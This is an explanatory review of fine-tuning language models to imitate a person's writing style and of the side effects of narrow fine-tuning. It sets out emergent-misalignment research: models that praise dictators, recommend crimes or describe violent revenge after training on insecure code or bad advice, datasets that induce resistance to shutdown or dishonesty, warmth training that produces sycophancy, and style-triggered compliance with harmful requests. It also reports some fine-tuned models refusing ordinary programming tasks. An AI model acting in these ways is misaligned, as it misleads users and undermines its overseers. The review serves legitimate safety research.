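Shaikh and colleagues report an average gain of 19 percentage points over the other methods, but some of those methods are weak. Compared with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the gain was about 12 points when GPT-4 was the judge and 13 in the user study, which is still large for four demonstrations.

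### InMyStyle: turning AI-edited text back into one's own

*Small Is Enough* (Chakravorty, 2026) addresses a different problem, that of someone who has used AI to tidy up their prose and wants their own wording back without losing the content. Its system, InMyStyle, trains a LoRA adapter for that person. The adapter rewrites one paragraph at a time and needs no instruction.

Three small language models each paraphrased every paragraph in the person's archive to create the training pairs. In half the pairs, the software also made the paraphrase sound more machine-written, for instance by changing "use" to "utilize" or adding a stock phrase. In 30% of pairs, it dropped a few words and swapped some letters. The adapter learned to turn each paraphrase back into the original paragraph, and was scored only on how well it predicted the person's own words.

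The study had one user, whose archive was about 36 scientific papers, many with co-authors. After cleaning, 487 paragraphs remained, each with three paraphrases, which gave 1,461 pairs. Chakravorty set aside 73 paragraphs for testing and kept all of their paraphrases out of the training data so that the adapter couldn't learn the test paragraphs during training.

Chakravorty trained adapters for Qwen models with 0.5, 1.5, 3 and 7 billion weights. All four scored between 0.689 and 0.695 on a combined measure that runs from 0 to 1, so the extra size brought no benefit on this measure. Training took under 10 minutes for the smallest model and 68 minutes for the largest.

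The combined measure doesn't show much about style, though, because a model could score well without rewriting anything. Similarity to the input counts for 25% of the score, and a paragraph returned unchanged would get all of it. It would also get half marks for removing stock phrases (15%) and for matching the user's sentence lengths and punctuation (5%), bringing its score to 0.35. The rest of the score comes from authorship (40%) and similarity to the user's original (15%). An unchanged paraphrase that scored 0.4 and 0.85 on those would total about 0.64. Chakravorty didn't test the models without adapters, so it isn't clear how much of the 0.69 comes from training.

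The results for authorship were weak. A classifier trained to tell the user's paragraphs from the paraphrases gave the rewrites a probability of 0.51–0.53 of being the user's, barely above even odds. Chakravorty acknowledges that the adapters mostly made the text sound more natural and did less to recover a personal style.

Five language models also judged how machine-written the paragraphs seemed, from 0 to 10. The rewrites averaged 5.34, which was 22% lower than the paraphrases at 6.85, while the user's own paragraphs averaged 3.47. The ratings varied widely by judge. ChatGPT rated the rewrites 39% lower than the paraphrases, but Mistral rated them only 10% lower. Mistral also rated the human paragraphs as more machine-written (7.67) than freely generated text (6.00). Larger models' rewrites tended to seem more human, averaging 4.45 for the largest model and 6.24 for the smallest, so size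 may matter after all. But the ratings covered only eight source paragraphs, and none of the judges were human.

### Novelists' complete works

Fine-tuning captured style much more convincingly in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025). Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4o on the complete works of each of 30 living authors, including Han Kang and Salman Rushdie. They split the books into excerpts, had GPT-4o describe what happened in each one, and trained that author's copy to write the excerpt from the description, which is essentially the same method as reverse instructions.

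The competition came from 28 writers at leading US creative-writing programmes, who imitated the same authors in up to 450 words. The same writers then judged the texts without knowing which were human, skipping their own, as did 516 college-educated general readers. The table gives the percentage of comparisons in which readers chose the AI's text:

| | Experts, prompted AI | Experts, fine-tuned AI | General readers, prompted AI | General readers, fine-tuned AI |
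|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closer to the author's style | 29% | 74% | 51% | 80% |
| Better written | 27% | 58% | 57% | 70% |

(The percentages for prompted AI are calculated from the paper's odds ratios, which sound more dramatic. The 74%, for example, corresponds to an odds ratio of 8.16.)

The experts' preference changed between two conditions that differed in more than fine-tuning. The prompted texts came from three models imitating 50 authors, while the fine-tuned texts all came from GPT-4o and covered only 30. The human writers had 20 sample excerpts, whereas the fine-tuned models had trained on everything the author had published. The readers also compared the AI's texts with other people's imitations, so the result doesn't mean that they preferred the AI's writing to Han Kang's own.

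Fine-tuning seems to have removed habits that experts dislike. Experts were less likely to choose a prompted model's text when a detector scored it as more machine-like, and clichés accounted for about 16% of that effect. After fine-tuning, clichés accounted for almost none of it. The amount of text by each author made little difference to readers' preferences.

*Can Good Writing Be Generative?* reports the same reversal among experts. When writers learned that they had preferred AI texts, many argued that the value of writing lies in the process and intention rather than the quality of the result. People who want a model to write something personal, such as their wedding vows, might come to a similar view.

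It is unclear why these models captured style so much better than InMyStyle. GPT-4o is much larger, and a novelist's voice is probably more distinctive than that of a co-authored paper. The task may also matter, because InMyStyle starts from a finished paragraph and has to preserve its content, which leaves little room to change anything else. Panza's results suggest that a small model can pick up a recognisable style when it writes the whole text itself.

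### What else the studies measured

The table shows what each study reported besides style:

| | Meaning and facts | Repeating private or training text | Other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panza | Word overlap with the real email | Nothing | Six general benchmarks, one user |
| DITTO | Nothing separate from style | Nothing | Programming, one author |
| InMyStyle | Similarity to the input paragraph | Nothing | Nothing |
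| Novelists' models | Nothing separate from quality | Overlap with the original excerpts | Nothing |

None of the studies counted invented or altered facts, but their sample outputs contain some. One instruction asked for an email saying the sender would be in the office on Thursday afternoon and Friday. The Panza model trained on the emails of Sara, an Enron employee, wrote that she would be out of the office on Friday. That mistake could make a colleague miss a meeting, but it would hardly affect a word-overlap score.

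The sample news article generated with DITTO quotes "Finance Minister Ryutaro Hashimoto" on two troubled Japanese banks. Hashimoto was prime minister at the time, and the model was given only the article's opening sentence, so it presumably made up the quotation. GPT-4 judged only which text sounded more like the author, and a plausible quotation probably helps with that.

In InMyStyle, the smallest model changed a sentence about people who like simple black coffee into one about strong and weak coffee. It also left out whole sentences from two of the three demonstration passages. Its average content similarity on the main test was still 0.94, so a high score on that measure doesn't rule out mistakes readers would care about.

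The effects on other tasks varied. David's Panza models kept between 98.4% and 99.7% of Llama's average score on general benchmarks. But with DITTO, training on one author cut the model's success rate on programming problems from 31% to 13%. Some of DITTO's models refused to write programs, with responses that said they did not know how.

Shaikh and colleagues fixed this by prompting the original model, before each task, to decide whether to use the personal adapter. It left the adapter off for the programming problems, and the success rate returned to 31%. This is practical for tasks unlike the user's writing, but it doesn't prevent the damage when the adapter is on. An email that explains a calculation in the user's own style would still be written with the altered weights.

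### Private text in the weights

Panza and InMyStyle keep the user's documents on the user's own machine, so they aren't sent to an AI company. But a fine-tuned model may contain private information from those documents, so the user has to protect the model file as carefully as the emails. The emails also mention other people, who haven't agreed to their use for training.

Panza is meant to retain personal details to some extent. One of its standard test prompts is a request for an email giving Peter the user's new address, which the model can write correctly only if it has the address. A model that can do this could also put a private detail into an email to the wrong person. Deleting an old email from the retrieval archive keeps it out of later prompts, but any trace in the weights remains until someone retrains the model without that email.

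None of the three personal systems was tested for how much of its archive the model would repeat. A simple test would be to add invented facts to the archive before training, then see whether they turn up in the model's emails to people who shouldn't know them.

Chakrabarty and colleagues found no passages copied word for word from the training books, but they checked only 30 short outputs. Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, later found that fine-tuning on one author's books can make a model reproduce long passages by other authors. This is a clear case of drift, because someone who wants a model to sound like Haruki Murakami hasn't asked for other authors' text.

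### Finished writing or edits?

A person's finished writing shows choices that edits rarely reveal, such as what they would put first or leave out. It also isn't influenced by a model's draft, as edits are. But it doesn't show which of the model's habits the person objects to, or whether they like all of their own. A sent email, for example, might be short only because its author was in a hurry. Chakravorty notes that the scientific papers also reflect the preferences of co-authors, reviewers and journals.

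The demonstrations in DITTO's user study fell in between. On average, people changed a bit less than half of GPT-4's draft, with an edit distance of 0.43 on a scale from 0 to 1. DITTO then treated the whole final version as the person's own writing, including the parts GPT-4 had written.

Both kinds of evidence are probably much more informative than choices among candidates. One of the DITTO researchers wrote four demonstrations and made 500 choices between pairs of the model's texts. Training on the choices gave much worse results than DITTO did with the demonstrations. The results were still worse when the model trained on the demonstrations first and then on the choices. This was only one person's data, but a plausible explanation is that choices can only rank texts the model already writes, and perhaps none of them sound like the person.

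There is no similar comparison between finished writing and edits. A fair one would give people equal time to write emails from scratch and to edit drafts, train a model on each set, and ask them weeks later which model's emails they would rather send. It should also cover different audiences. In tests, DITTO tended to help more when an author's demonstrations resembled one another (a correlation of 0.42), so a mixture of jokes to friends and letters to a landlord may be harder to learn from than either alone.

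## Narrow fine-tuning that changed behaviour elsewhere

Training on one author's writing made DITTO's model worse at programming. Besides reducing skill, fine-tuning on a narrow set of texts can change a model's recommendations, the goals it states and even the century its answers seem to come from. The best-known case involved fine-tuning on computer code.

### Insecure code and violent answers

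For *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues fine-tuned several models on 6,000 requests for Python code, each answered with code that contained an undisclosed security flaw. The researchers then asked the models about other subjects, such as what they would do as ruler of the world. Some answers praised dictators or recommended crimes (Nadaf, *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, 2026). The effect was strongest in GPT-4o and in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open model for programming, according to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025).

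Another language model scored each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment (roughly, how well it fitted human values) and for coherence. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence, which excluded garbled text. On eight selected questions, 20% of answers were misaligned, compared with 6% on 48 questions fixed in advance. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, point out that Betley and colleagues chose the eight afterwards because those questions had produced interesting behaviour. The 6% is therefore the better guide to how often the problem appeared.

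In a control experiment, the user asked for the same insecure code for a security course. Models trained on this version mostly gave normal answers to the other questions, and so did models trained on secure code.

The insecure code was nearly identical in both versions, so the code alone can't explain the change. The natural explanation is the one Marks and colleagues give, that the model learned what kind of author would write each answer. Someone who gives a beginner flawed code without a warning is probably careless or malicious, while someone who gives it to a teacher who asked for it is just being helpful. Bayes' rule shows how such evidence adds up:

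$$\frac{P(\text{malicious} \mid \text{text})}{P(\text{honest} \mid \text{text})} = \frac{P(\text{malicious})}{P(\text{honest})} \times \frac{P(\text{text} \mid \text{malicious})}{P(\text{text} \mid \text{honest})}$$

Suppose the odds that the author is malicious start at 1 to 1,000, and a malicious author is twice as likely as an honest one to hand over flawed code. Ten independent examples multiply the odds by 2¹⁰, or 1,024, which makes them about even. In the security-course version, both authors are equally likely to write the code, so the odds stay at 1 to 1,000. A model doesn't do this calculation, but training strengthens whatever makes the training texts more likely, and writing as a malicious character makes the flawed code more likely.

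Another possible explanation for the control is that the model learned the bad behaviour but tied it to requests that mention a security course, which the test questions never did. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) cites a study by Dubiński and colleagues in which this happened with a similar method. Models trained with an added prompt that asked for the bad behaviour or explained it looked normal on standard tests, but cues from the training context could bring the misalignment back.

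### Traces of a character inside the model

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, found the same effect with bad advice. They trained GPT-4o on wrong answers in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance. Each of the eight sets made the model broadly misaligned, while training on correct answers didn't. The model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank when asked for ways to make money quickly.

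Wang and colleagues then looked for the cause with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a model's internal activity into many features, each of which tends to respond to a recognisable kind of text. One feature that became more active after training usually responds to speech by morally questionable characters, so they call it the "toxic persona" feature. Strengthening it in the original GPT-4o produced misaligned answers, and suppressing it in the fine-tuned models reduced them, so the feature is probably part of the cause. Several other features that affected misalignment were related to sarcasm.

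These characters seem to come from pre-training. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) searched a million web documents for text that activated similar features in open models, and found stories about villains and domination.

Nadaf tested whether the character existed before fine-tuning. He had a Qwen model with 14 billion weights read the same response twice, once with a prompt describing the speaker as reckless and once as careful, and recorded how its internal activity differed. Blocking those differences throughout fine-tuning cut misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while blocking random directions in that activity changed nothing. Blocking the differences also stopped the model from learning the narrow bad behaviour, so the experiment doesn't show that a model can learn that behaviour without taking on the character.

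Nadaf also found that about 82% of the persona pattern lay outside the pattern for writing style, so the two are mostly separate. But the overlap was still more than 100 times what chance would produce, so a change of style might affect character.

A single "bad character" feature can't explain every case. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) identified the internal direction associated with misalignment in a model trained on insecure code. Removing that direction from a copy trained on bad medical advice increased misalignment. Changing the format of the training data without changing its content also changed the misalignment rate significantly.

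### Weaker and failed replications

Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced the original result in GPT-4o, but it appeared in both training runs for only two of 12 open models, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, both very large. They counted a model as affected only if training on insecure code made its answers significantly worse than training on secure code. In one test, the model had to complete a sentence about what it would do if someone betrayed it. When trained on secure code, DeepSeek-V3.1 said it would "end the friendship", but when trained on insecure code, it described hunting the person down with a gun.

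Larger models tended to be more affected, and Schreiber and Goldstein found a stronger link with size when they trained on medical data (a correlation of 0.90, compared with 0.67 for insecure code). Nadaf's smaller model also became misaligned after training on bad advice, but it didn't reproduce the security-course control. After training on insecure code, 1.8–5.2% of its answers were misaligned, compared with 4.5–8.0% after training on the security-course version. The first training step on insecure code pushed the model slightly further towards misaligned answers than the first step on the security-course version, but a step on ordinary chat pushed it further than either. The control is therefore weaker evidence for smaller models than for GPT-4o.

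The training method may matter too. *Why does training on insecure code make models broadly misaligned?* (Cundy, 2025) compared LoRA adapters of different ranks, which determine how many weights an adapter has. Across ranks from 2 to 512, misalignment peaked at about 50. Cundy suggests that a limited adapter can't easily learn a new skill, so training changes the model's personality instead. If so, there is some reason to distrust personal adapters, but it isn't obvious why misalignment wasn't highest in the smallest adapters.

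In Schreiber and Goldstein's study, the models had usually learned most of the coding task before they became misaligned, so a long training run on a small archive may be riskier than a short one. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) describes how easily such experiments can mislead. A few good examples seemed to correct a misaligned model almost at once, largely because the good and bad examples differed in length.

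Newer models may be less susceptible. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) compares eight open models, and the two most recent, Gemma 4-31B and Qwen3.8-27B, were the least affected. The other six showed no consistent trend by age.

### Bird names and business skills

Harmless training text, not just insecure code, can suggest an unexpected author. In a second set of experiments by Betley's group, training on outdated names for birds made a model answer as if it were living in the 19th century. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026) describes this case and a commercial one, in which Anthropic trained Claude Opus 4.7 on a dataset of business skills that turned out after release to have made the model more dishonest.

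Ye and colleagues searched for more datasets like these. Their software generated sets of about 150 ordinary-looking questions and answers, trained a small Qwen model on each, and kept those that made one of eight target behaviours more common. It found 6,575 such sets, and 72% of them had the same effect on all five other models tested. After training on one set of everyday questions unrelated to distress, a model responded to criticism with repeated apologies.

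People were poor at predicting the effects. Of the guesses analysed from 21 machine-learning researchers, 63% named a behaviour that the dataset caused, compared with 50% of random guesses. Random guesses did this well because most of the datasets caused several of the behaviours. GPT-5.6 Sol was right 86% of the time, partly because it often guessed resistance to shutdown, which two-thirds of the datasets caused.

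Reading through an archive before training on it is therefore a weak safeguard. But the search was for datasets with side effects, so we can't tell from the 6,575 how common such effects are in ordinary writing. The effects were often small, and some disappeared when Ye and colleagues trained a model on the same data again.

*Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) describes two models, one trained to prefer coastal sports teams and the other to prefer southern ones. The researchers expected each model to pick up its region's politics. Neither did, and the two behaved much alike. Both gave noticeably different political answers from the original model, perhaps because the training had taught them to express opinions. *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test* (2025) reports that training on ordinary tasks, such as summarising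 and classifying text, also changed models' scores on political questionnaires.

### Habits applied in the wrong place

Some side effects have simpler explanations than the model taking on a new character. *InstructReplay* (2026) describes three models trained on short factual answers. Their scores fell by 35 points on average on tests that required a written answer, but changed by at most three points on a multiple-choice test that scored only the probability the model gave each option. The models still had most of their knowledge, but they had learned to answer in one sentence, so they skipped the reasoning or ignored the required format. A person who always shortens a model's drafts could teach it the same habit.

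Training a model on behaviour that is right in one context can also cause harm in another. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) reports on models trained only on behaviour that was right in its original setting, then tested where the same behaviour was wrong. Misaligned answers about gender equality rose from 0.6–3.4% to 29.2–51.1%, and those about privacy rose from 0.2–2.4% to 11.9–31.2%. Similarly, if someone rightly cuts condolences from invoices and retrains a model on those edits, the model might also leave condolences out of a letter to a widow.

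### Refusals after ordinary fine-tuning

*Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi et al., 2023) appeared before anyone had described emergent misalignment. It reported that fine-tuning on even common, harmless datasets made models less safe, though harmful data had a larger effect.

Later tests on newer models mostly confirm the effect, but its size varies. Schreiber and Goldstein cite a 2025 study by Rim and colleagues in which harmless fine-tuning raised the rate of harmful responses by 6.51% in models of the standard design. This is why Schreiber and Goldstein used training on secure code as their baseline. Wang and colleagues also tested a version of GPT-4o without safety training, which already gave misaligned answers 7% of the time. Training it on harmless human-written data as much as tripled that rate.

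In *When Style Breaks Safety*, Xiao, Tonekaboni and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 1,000 harmless requests, each phrased as a request for a list or for a poem. The model became much more likely to comply with harmful requests in the style it had been trained on, probably because it had learned to associate that style with harmless requests. The risk was lower when the training data also contained requests with no particular style.

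### Training on style alone

Few experiments change only a model's style and then test its factual accuracy, values or refusals. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) ran the most careful one, reported in *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*. They took 3,667 messages and replies from real conversations with language models and had each reply rewritten in a warmer tone with the same content. They then fine-tuned five models, including GPT-4o and two versions of Llama, on the warm replies.

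The warm models made more mistakes on medical questions, general knowledge, common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. The table gives the average increase in the error rate compared with the original models:

| What the user added to the question | Increase in errors (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.4 |
| A statement of sadness | 11.9 |
| A false belief about the answer | 11.0 |
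| A false belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

Training these models to sound warm was apparently enough to make them sycophantic, without the training on users' ratings that contributed to sycophancy in other cases. In human writing, warm people often soften bad news or avoid contradicting a friend, so a model that learns the tone may learn that tendency too.

Ibrahim and colleagues ruled out several other explanations. The warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, apart from one small model on one test, and refused harmful requests about as often. Two models trained on colder versions of the same replies did roughly as well as the originals or better, so fine-tuning in general didn't cause the problems. Asking for warmth in the prompt caused similar but smaller and less consistent problems, so avoiding fine-tuning doesn't entirely remove the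 risk.

The other evidence on style is weaker. The forum post *Profanity causes emergent misalignment, but with qualitatively different results than insecure code* describes training a small Llama model on about 2,000 encyclopedia-style answers with swear words added and the facts kept. Many of the model's answers to Betley's questions got poor alignment scores, but the scoring model gave lower scores for swearing even when instructed to ignore it. The experimenter reread the 75 lowest-scoring answers and judged ten clearly malicious and two merely selfish. A model trained on the clean versions produced no malicious answers. The swearing model mostly came across as a rude person rather than a villain, which fits the idea that it had inferred a character from the style. *Will Any Crap Cause Emergent Misalignment?* describes a similar informal test that used crude but harmless answers as training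 data.

*Fine-tuning on simulated data outperforms prompting for agent tone of voice* (2025) is more reassuring. Its models learned a conversational tone with no measured loss of quality. But the paper checked only whether each reply was similar in meaning to the expected one, which wouldn't have caught the warm models' tendency to agree with false beliefs about medicine.

### How much one person's edits could reveal

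None of these experiments used one person's real edits. Such edits could still be a concern because they are consistent evidence about their author. Suppose a cold person is only 1.1 times as likely as a friendly but busy one to delete an opening pleasantry. A hundred independent deletions would multiply the odds of coldness by 1.1¹⁰⁰, or nearly 14,000. One person's deletions aren't independent, so this greatly overstates the evidence, but mild edits can still add up if they all point the same way. Nadaf also found that spreading a fixed amount of bad advice over four subjects made a model more misaligned than the sum of the separate effects could explain. Likewise, a habit may look more like a trait if someone applies it to emails, reports and notes than if they apply it only to emails.

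Most people make a mixture of edits, such as correcting a date, cutting a cliché or adding a kind word. In Wang and colleagues' experiments with mixed data, misalignment appeared when 25% of the health advice was wrong, but insecure code had to make up 75% of the coding answers. A person's edits would usually contain nothing as bad as either. But mixing is less protective than those thresholds suggest. The toxic persona feature became more active when only 5% of the data was bad, and Dubiński and colleagues found that models trained on a mixture could still misbehave when the prompt resembled the bad part of the data. A model that keeps different styles separate would be ideal for someone who is curt at work and warm at home, provided it correctly identifies which kind of message it is writing.

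Edited drafts are also close to what the model would have written itself, and there is some direct evidence that this helps. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on ordinary human-written answers and code, and within five to ten training steps it gave slightly incoherent and sometimes misaligned answers. The activation of the toxic persona feature hardly changed, so this was probably a different problem from the one with insecure code. When GPT-4o first made tiny changes to the human texts, many barely noticeable, training on the edited versions caused less incoherence and less misalignment.

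Keeping edits close to the model's own text doesn't always prevent side effects. Ibrahim and colleagues' warm replies were also rewrites of a model's text with the content kept, but training on them still made the models less accurate. This is probably because, unlike ordinary edits, the rewrites all changed the tone in the same direction. If so, the most worrying edits are those that consistently make drafts more agreeable or more confident. The results for cold replies suggest that making drafts shorter and more direct is less of a risk to factual accuracy, but Ibrahim and colleagues didn't test whether the cold models were less kind.

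Askin (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, found that misalignment spread more to prompts that shared the training data's task than to prompts that shared its subject. If that holds for style, training on edited budget emails would affect a condolence email more than a budget calculation.

Betley and colleagues' control suggests a way to test for all this. One model would train on a person's edited emails with the original prompts. A second would train on the same emails, but each prompt would also request the style the person wanted, such as "no opening pleasantries". The edits would then be much weaker evidence of the author's character, because anyone following the request would have written the same thing. If the second model's answers about a bereavement or a false medical belief changed less than the first's, the first had probably inferred a character from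 the edits. The second would also need testing with the style request in the prompt, in case it had learned to show that character only when someone asks for brevity.

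## Removing a model's writing habits and testing what else changed

Anyone with a laptop can fine-tune a small model, but they have to test for themselves what else the training changed. In *Qwen3-4B with the AI writing tics trained out*, Kannike (2026) describes an attempt to do both the training and the testing. It is one author's unreviewed report on his own model, so it is more useful as a worked example than as evidence.

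### A model trained on 161 answers

Kannike wanted Qwen3-4B-Instruct, an assistant with 4 billion parameters, to drop common AI phrasing without being told to in the prompt. He wrote a program that detects habits such as em dashes, lists of three, "it's not X, it's Y" and words like "delve". Its score is the weighted total of these habits per 1,000 words. Human writing usually scores below 15.

The training answers came from a "teacher", the same small model with extra help. This varied by round and included instructions to write plainly and changes to the model's internal workings. A LoRA adapter then learned to produce the teacher's answers from the prompt alone.

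In the third and final round, the teacher wrote three answers to each of 288 prompts. Programs rejected any answer that scored 12 or more for habits, was garbled, or didn't do what the prompt asked. About 30% passed, which gave Kannike answers for 161 prompts. If every answer had had the same 30% chance of passing, about 189 prompts would have had a usable answer. Some prompts were evidently harder for the teacher, and the filter left many of those out of the training data.

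Kannike mentions no hand-editing. His own taste went into the rules, and he read a sample of each model's answers. The table compares three versions on 40 prompts held out of training:

| | Original | Second round | Released |
|---|---|---|---|
| Habit score per 1,000 words | 121 | 9.9 | 12.5 |
| Answers that did what the prompt asked | 78% | 60% | 80% |
| Clauses joined with ", which" or ", so", per 100 words | about 0.05 | 1.4 | 0.3 |

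(The 0.05 is calculated from Kannike's statement that the second-round model used these joins 28 times as often as the original.)

The released model also answered all 30 questions correctly in a factual quiz. To measure drift, Kannike compared its predictions with the original model's on 22 passages of human prose. The released model's predictions had shifted about a third as far as the original model's did when he steered its activity while it was writing.

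Thirty questions are too few to rule out a small loss of knowledge. A model that got 5% of such questions wrong would still get a perfect score about one time in five. The drift figure is also hard to interpret, because it compares the model only with another altered version.

### A better score and worse writing

The second-round model had the lowest habit score of the three, but it wrote badly. An opinion piece about a company's new software never took a position. A blog post about moving to a new city turned into a third-person story about a family with a leaking flat. In a piece about houseplants, the model cited a university study that didn't exist.

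It had also picked up a new habit of joining sentences with ", which" and ", so". Kannike's instructions to the teacher had recommended this, and two rounds of imitation amplified it. The habit program didn't count these joins, so they didn't affect the score.

Kannike then added checks for the problems he had noticed. For example, an opinion piece had to state a position early, and an email had to open with a greeting. He also told the teacher not to invent studies. The habit score then rose from 9.9 to 12.5. This could easily be chance, since the released model scored 10.2 in one run and 12.5 in another.

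With the new checks, invented studies nearly disappeared, but the model still made up names and places, such as a coffee shop on Maple Street run by a woman called Maria. Kannike attributes this to the training, which rewarded concrete detail in every round. He also calls the model's voice flat, and it still uses ", which" about six times as often as the original model. He tested only short English prose and hasn't run a blind test with readers.

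Most of the improvement in the score didn't require training. The original model scored about 15 with a plain-style prompt and steering, so together they achieved about 98% of the reduction. But this setup needs special code whenever the model runs, and it changed the model's predictions on ordinary prose more than training did.

### Does KL divergence predict forgetting?

The best-known way to limit drift is to penalise KL divergence from the reference model. The main reason to expect this to work is that Shenfeld and colleagues found that KL divergence predicted forgetting much better than the alternatives they tried. In their toy task, it explained 96% of the variation in forgetting, while the size of the changes to the weights or to the model's internal activity explained 34–58%.

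They also offer an explanation for why reinforcement learning forgets less, which they call RL's Razor: among the many ways to do a new task, reinforcement learning tends to find one close to the original model. Suppose *p* is the original model and *S* is the set of outputs a person would accept. Among all models that write only acceptable outputs, the closest to the original keeps the same relative proportions within *S*. Its divergence is

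$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q \parallel p) = -\log_2 p(S)$$

where *q* is the new model. If 40% of the original's emails already lack a pleasantry, a model that never writes one can be as close as log₂(1/0.4), or 1.32 bits. A model that also changed its sign-offs would be further away for no benefit. Reinforcement learning stays fairly close to the minimum because it keeps sampling from the model and strengthening the outputs that succeed.

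Kannike's filter also keeps only acceptable outputs, but those outputs came from an altered teacher. The filter therefore kept the trained model close to that teacher, and not necessarily to the original model.

Later work suggests the link between divergence and forgetting is less reliable. *Retaining by Doing* found a correlation of only 0.52 across its models, methods and tasks. In one small Qwen model, training on general-knowledge questions produced a divergence of 3.0 and a loss of 14.0 points on other tasks, while training to follow instructions produced a divergence of 25.0 and a loss of 3.0 points. A divergence limit that is safe for one kind of training could therefore be much too loose for another.

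In *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*, Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026) report a case where the model trained with reinforcement learning diverged more than the SFT model but forgot less. They suggest that retention depends on preserving the internal components the original model relied on. The reinforcement-learning model kept about 68% of the attention heads they had identified as important, compared with 52% for the SFT model. This doesn't directly contradict Shenfeld and colleagues, because Rojas Nunez and colleagues measured divergence on the old tasks instead of the new one. They also tested only one model, and started its reinforcement learning from the SFT version.

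### Penalties and mixed-in data

A penalty can help only if training would otherwise move the model too far. *Retaining by Doing* tested reinforcement learning with and without a KL penalty, and forgetting was usually similarly low in both cases. The exception was Llama models trained to follow instructions. The penalty therefore wasn't the main reason reinforcement learning preserved old skills.

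SFT has more forgetting to prevent. For SFT on a person's edits, the loss with a KL penalty could be

$$L(\theta) = L_{\text{edits}}(\theta) + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{x \sim G}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x) \parallel \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\big)\big]$$

where *G* is a collection of prompts and *λ* sets the strength of the penalty. The choice of prompts matters. If *G* contains budget emails, the penalty resists the change the person wants. It would probably work better with prompts where nothing should change, such as medical questions and letters of condolence.

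There is more evidence for penalties on changes to the weights, which reduced forgetting in translation models. *Mitigating Forgetting in Low Rank Adaptation* (2025) applies one to LoRA adapters and reports that it kept performance on the original tasks about 4 percentage points higher than without it. Stronger penalties preserved more of that performance, but the model learned the new task more slowly or less well.

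Mixing general examples into the training data is simpler. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) uses a toy model to show why this can matter so much for SFT. The model produces old behaviour with probability *b* and new behaviour otherwise. If the training data contain only new behaviour, the best fit is *b* = 0, even though the model could keep both. If 20% of the data show old behaviour, the best fit is *b* = 0.2.

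Real models are less fragile than the toy model because their behaviour depends on the prompt, and the toy model has no prompts. Still, the theory fits the results with doctors' notes, where mixing in old training examples helped. Someone without the original training data could instead mix in the unaltered model's own answers to a wide range of prompts. Kannike's 161 answers covered only a few kinds of short prose.

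### LoRA and adapters that can be switched off

LoRA limits how complicated the change to the model can be. For a block of weights *W* with *d* rows and *k* columns, training leaves *W* alone and adds the product of two much smaller blocks:

$$W' = W + \gamma AB$$

Here *A* has *d* rows and *r* columns, *B* has *r* rows and *k* columns, *r* is the adapter's rank, and *γ* is a fixed scale. With *d* = *k* = 4,096 and *r* = 16, training adjusts about 131,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million, or 0.8% as many.

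*LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (Biderman, Portes and colleagues, 2024) compared adapters with full fine-tuning, which changes all the weights, on Llama 2 7B. After training on programming questions, the fully tuned model averaged 41.4% on three tests of common sense and science, while the model with a rank-64 adapter averaged 50.9%. But the adapter model learned less programming, solving 41.7% of problems after four passes through the data, while full fine-tuning peaked at 49.7%.

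A rank-256 adapter learned programming as well as full fine-tuning did and forgot less. In mathematics, an adapter of the same rank forgot nearly as much as full fine-tuning, which had a slightly better balance of learning and forgetting. How much an adapter reduces forgetting therefore depends on the task as well as the rank.

*LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (2024) later found that adapters forgot less than full fine-tuning even when both fitted the new task equally well. But with a high learning rate, adapters could forget more. These studies measured skills and knowledge, so they don't show that a small adapter protects a model's character.

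The most reliable protection is to switch the adapter off, since removing *γAB* restores the original model exactly, unless someone has merged the adapter into the weights and discarded the original. Kannike published the adapter separately, along with a tiny edit to four of the model's neurons. He trained the adapter with that edit in place, so a user has to switch both on or off together.

As with DITTO, switching protects only the tasks that don't need the personal style. An attached adapter may also affect text unlike the text it was trained on. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) found that narrow fine-tuning left clear traces in models' internal activity even at the start of random, unrelated text.

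### Training on the model's own outputs

How much a model forgets also depends on who wrote the training text. *Retaining by Doing* compared SFT on answers by a larger Llama model with reinforcement learning, in which the model learns from its own answers. The table shows the change in percentage points on the trained task, and the average change on other tasks, which included mathematics and safety tests:

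| Model and trained task | SFT, trained task | SFT, other tasks | RL, trained task | RL, other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, following instructions | +25.2 | −27.8 | +18.4 | −3.4 |
| Llama 8B, general knowledge | +11.1 | −38.5 | +14.6 | +0.2 |
| Llama 8B, arithmetic puzzles | +25.5 | −36.4 | +60.4 | +0.5 |
| Qwen 7B, following instructions | +24.2 | −5.6 | +17.0 | −0.2 |
| Qwen 7B, general knowledge | +9.4 | −14.6 | +8.4 | −0.2 |
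| Qwen 7B, arithmetic puzzles | +10.4 | −29.2 | +29.2 | +0.3 |

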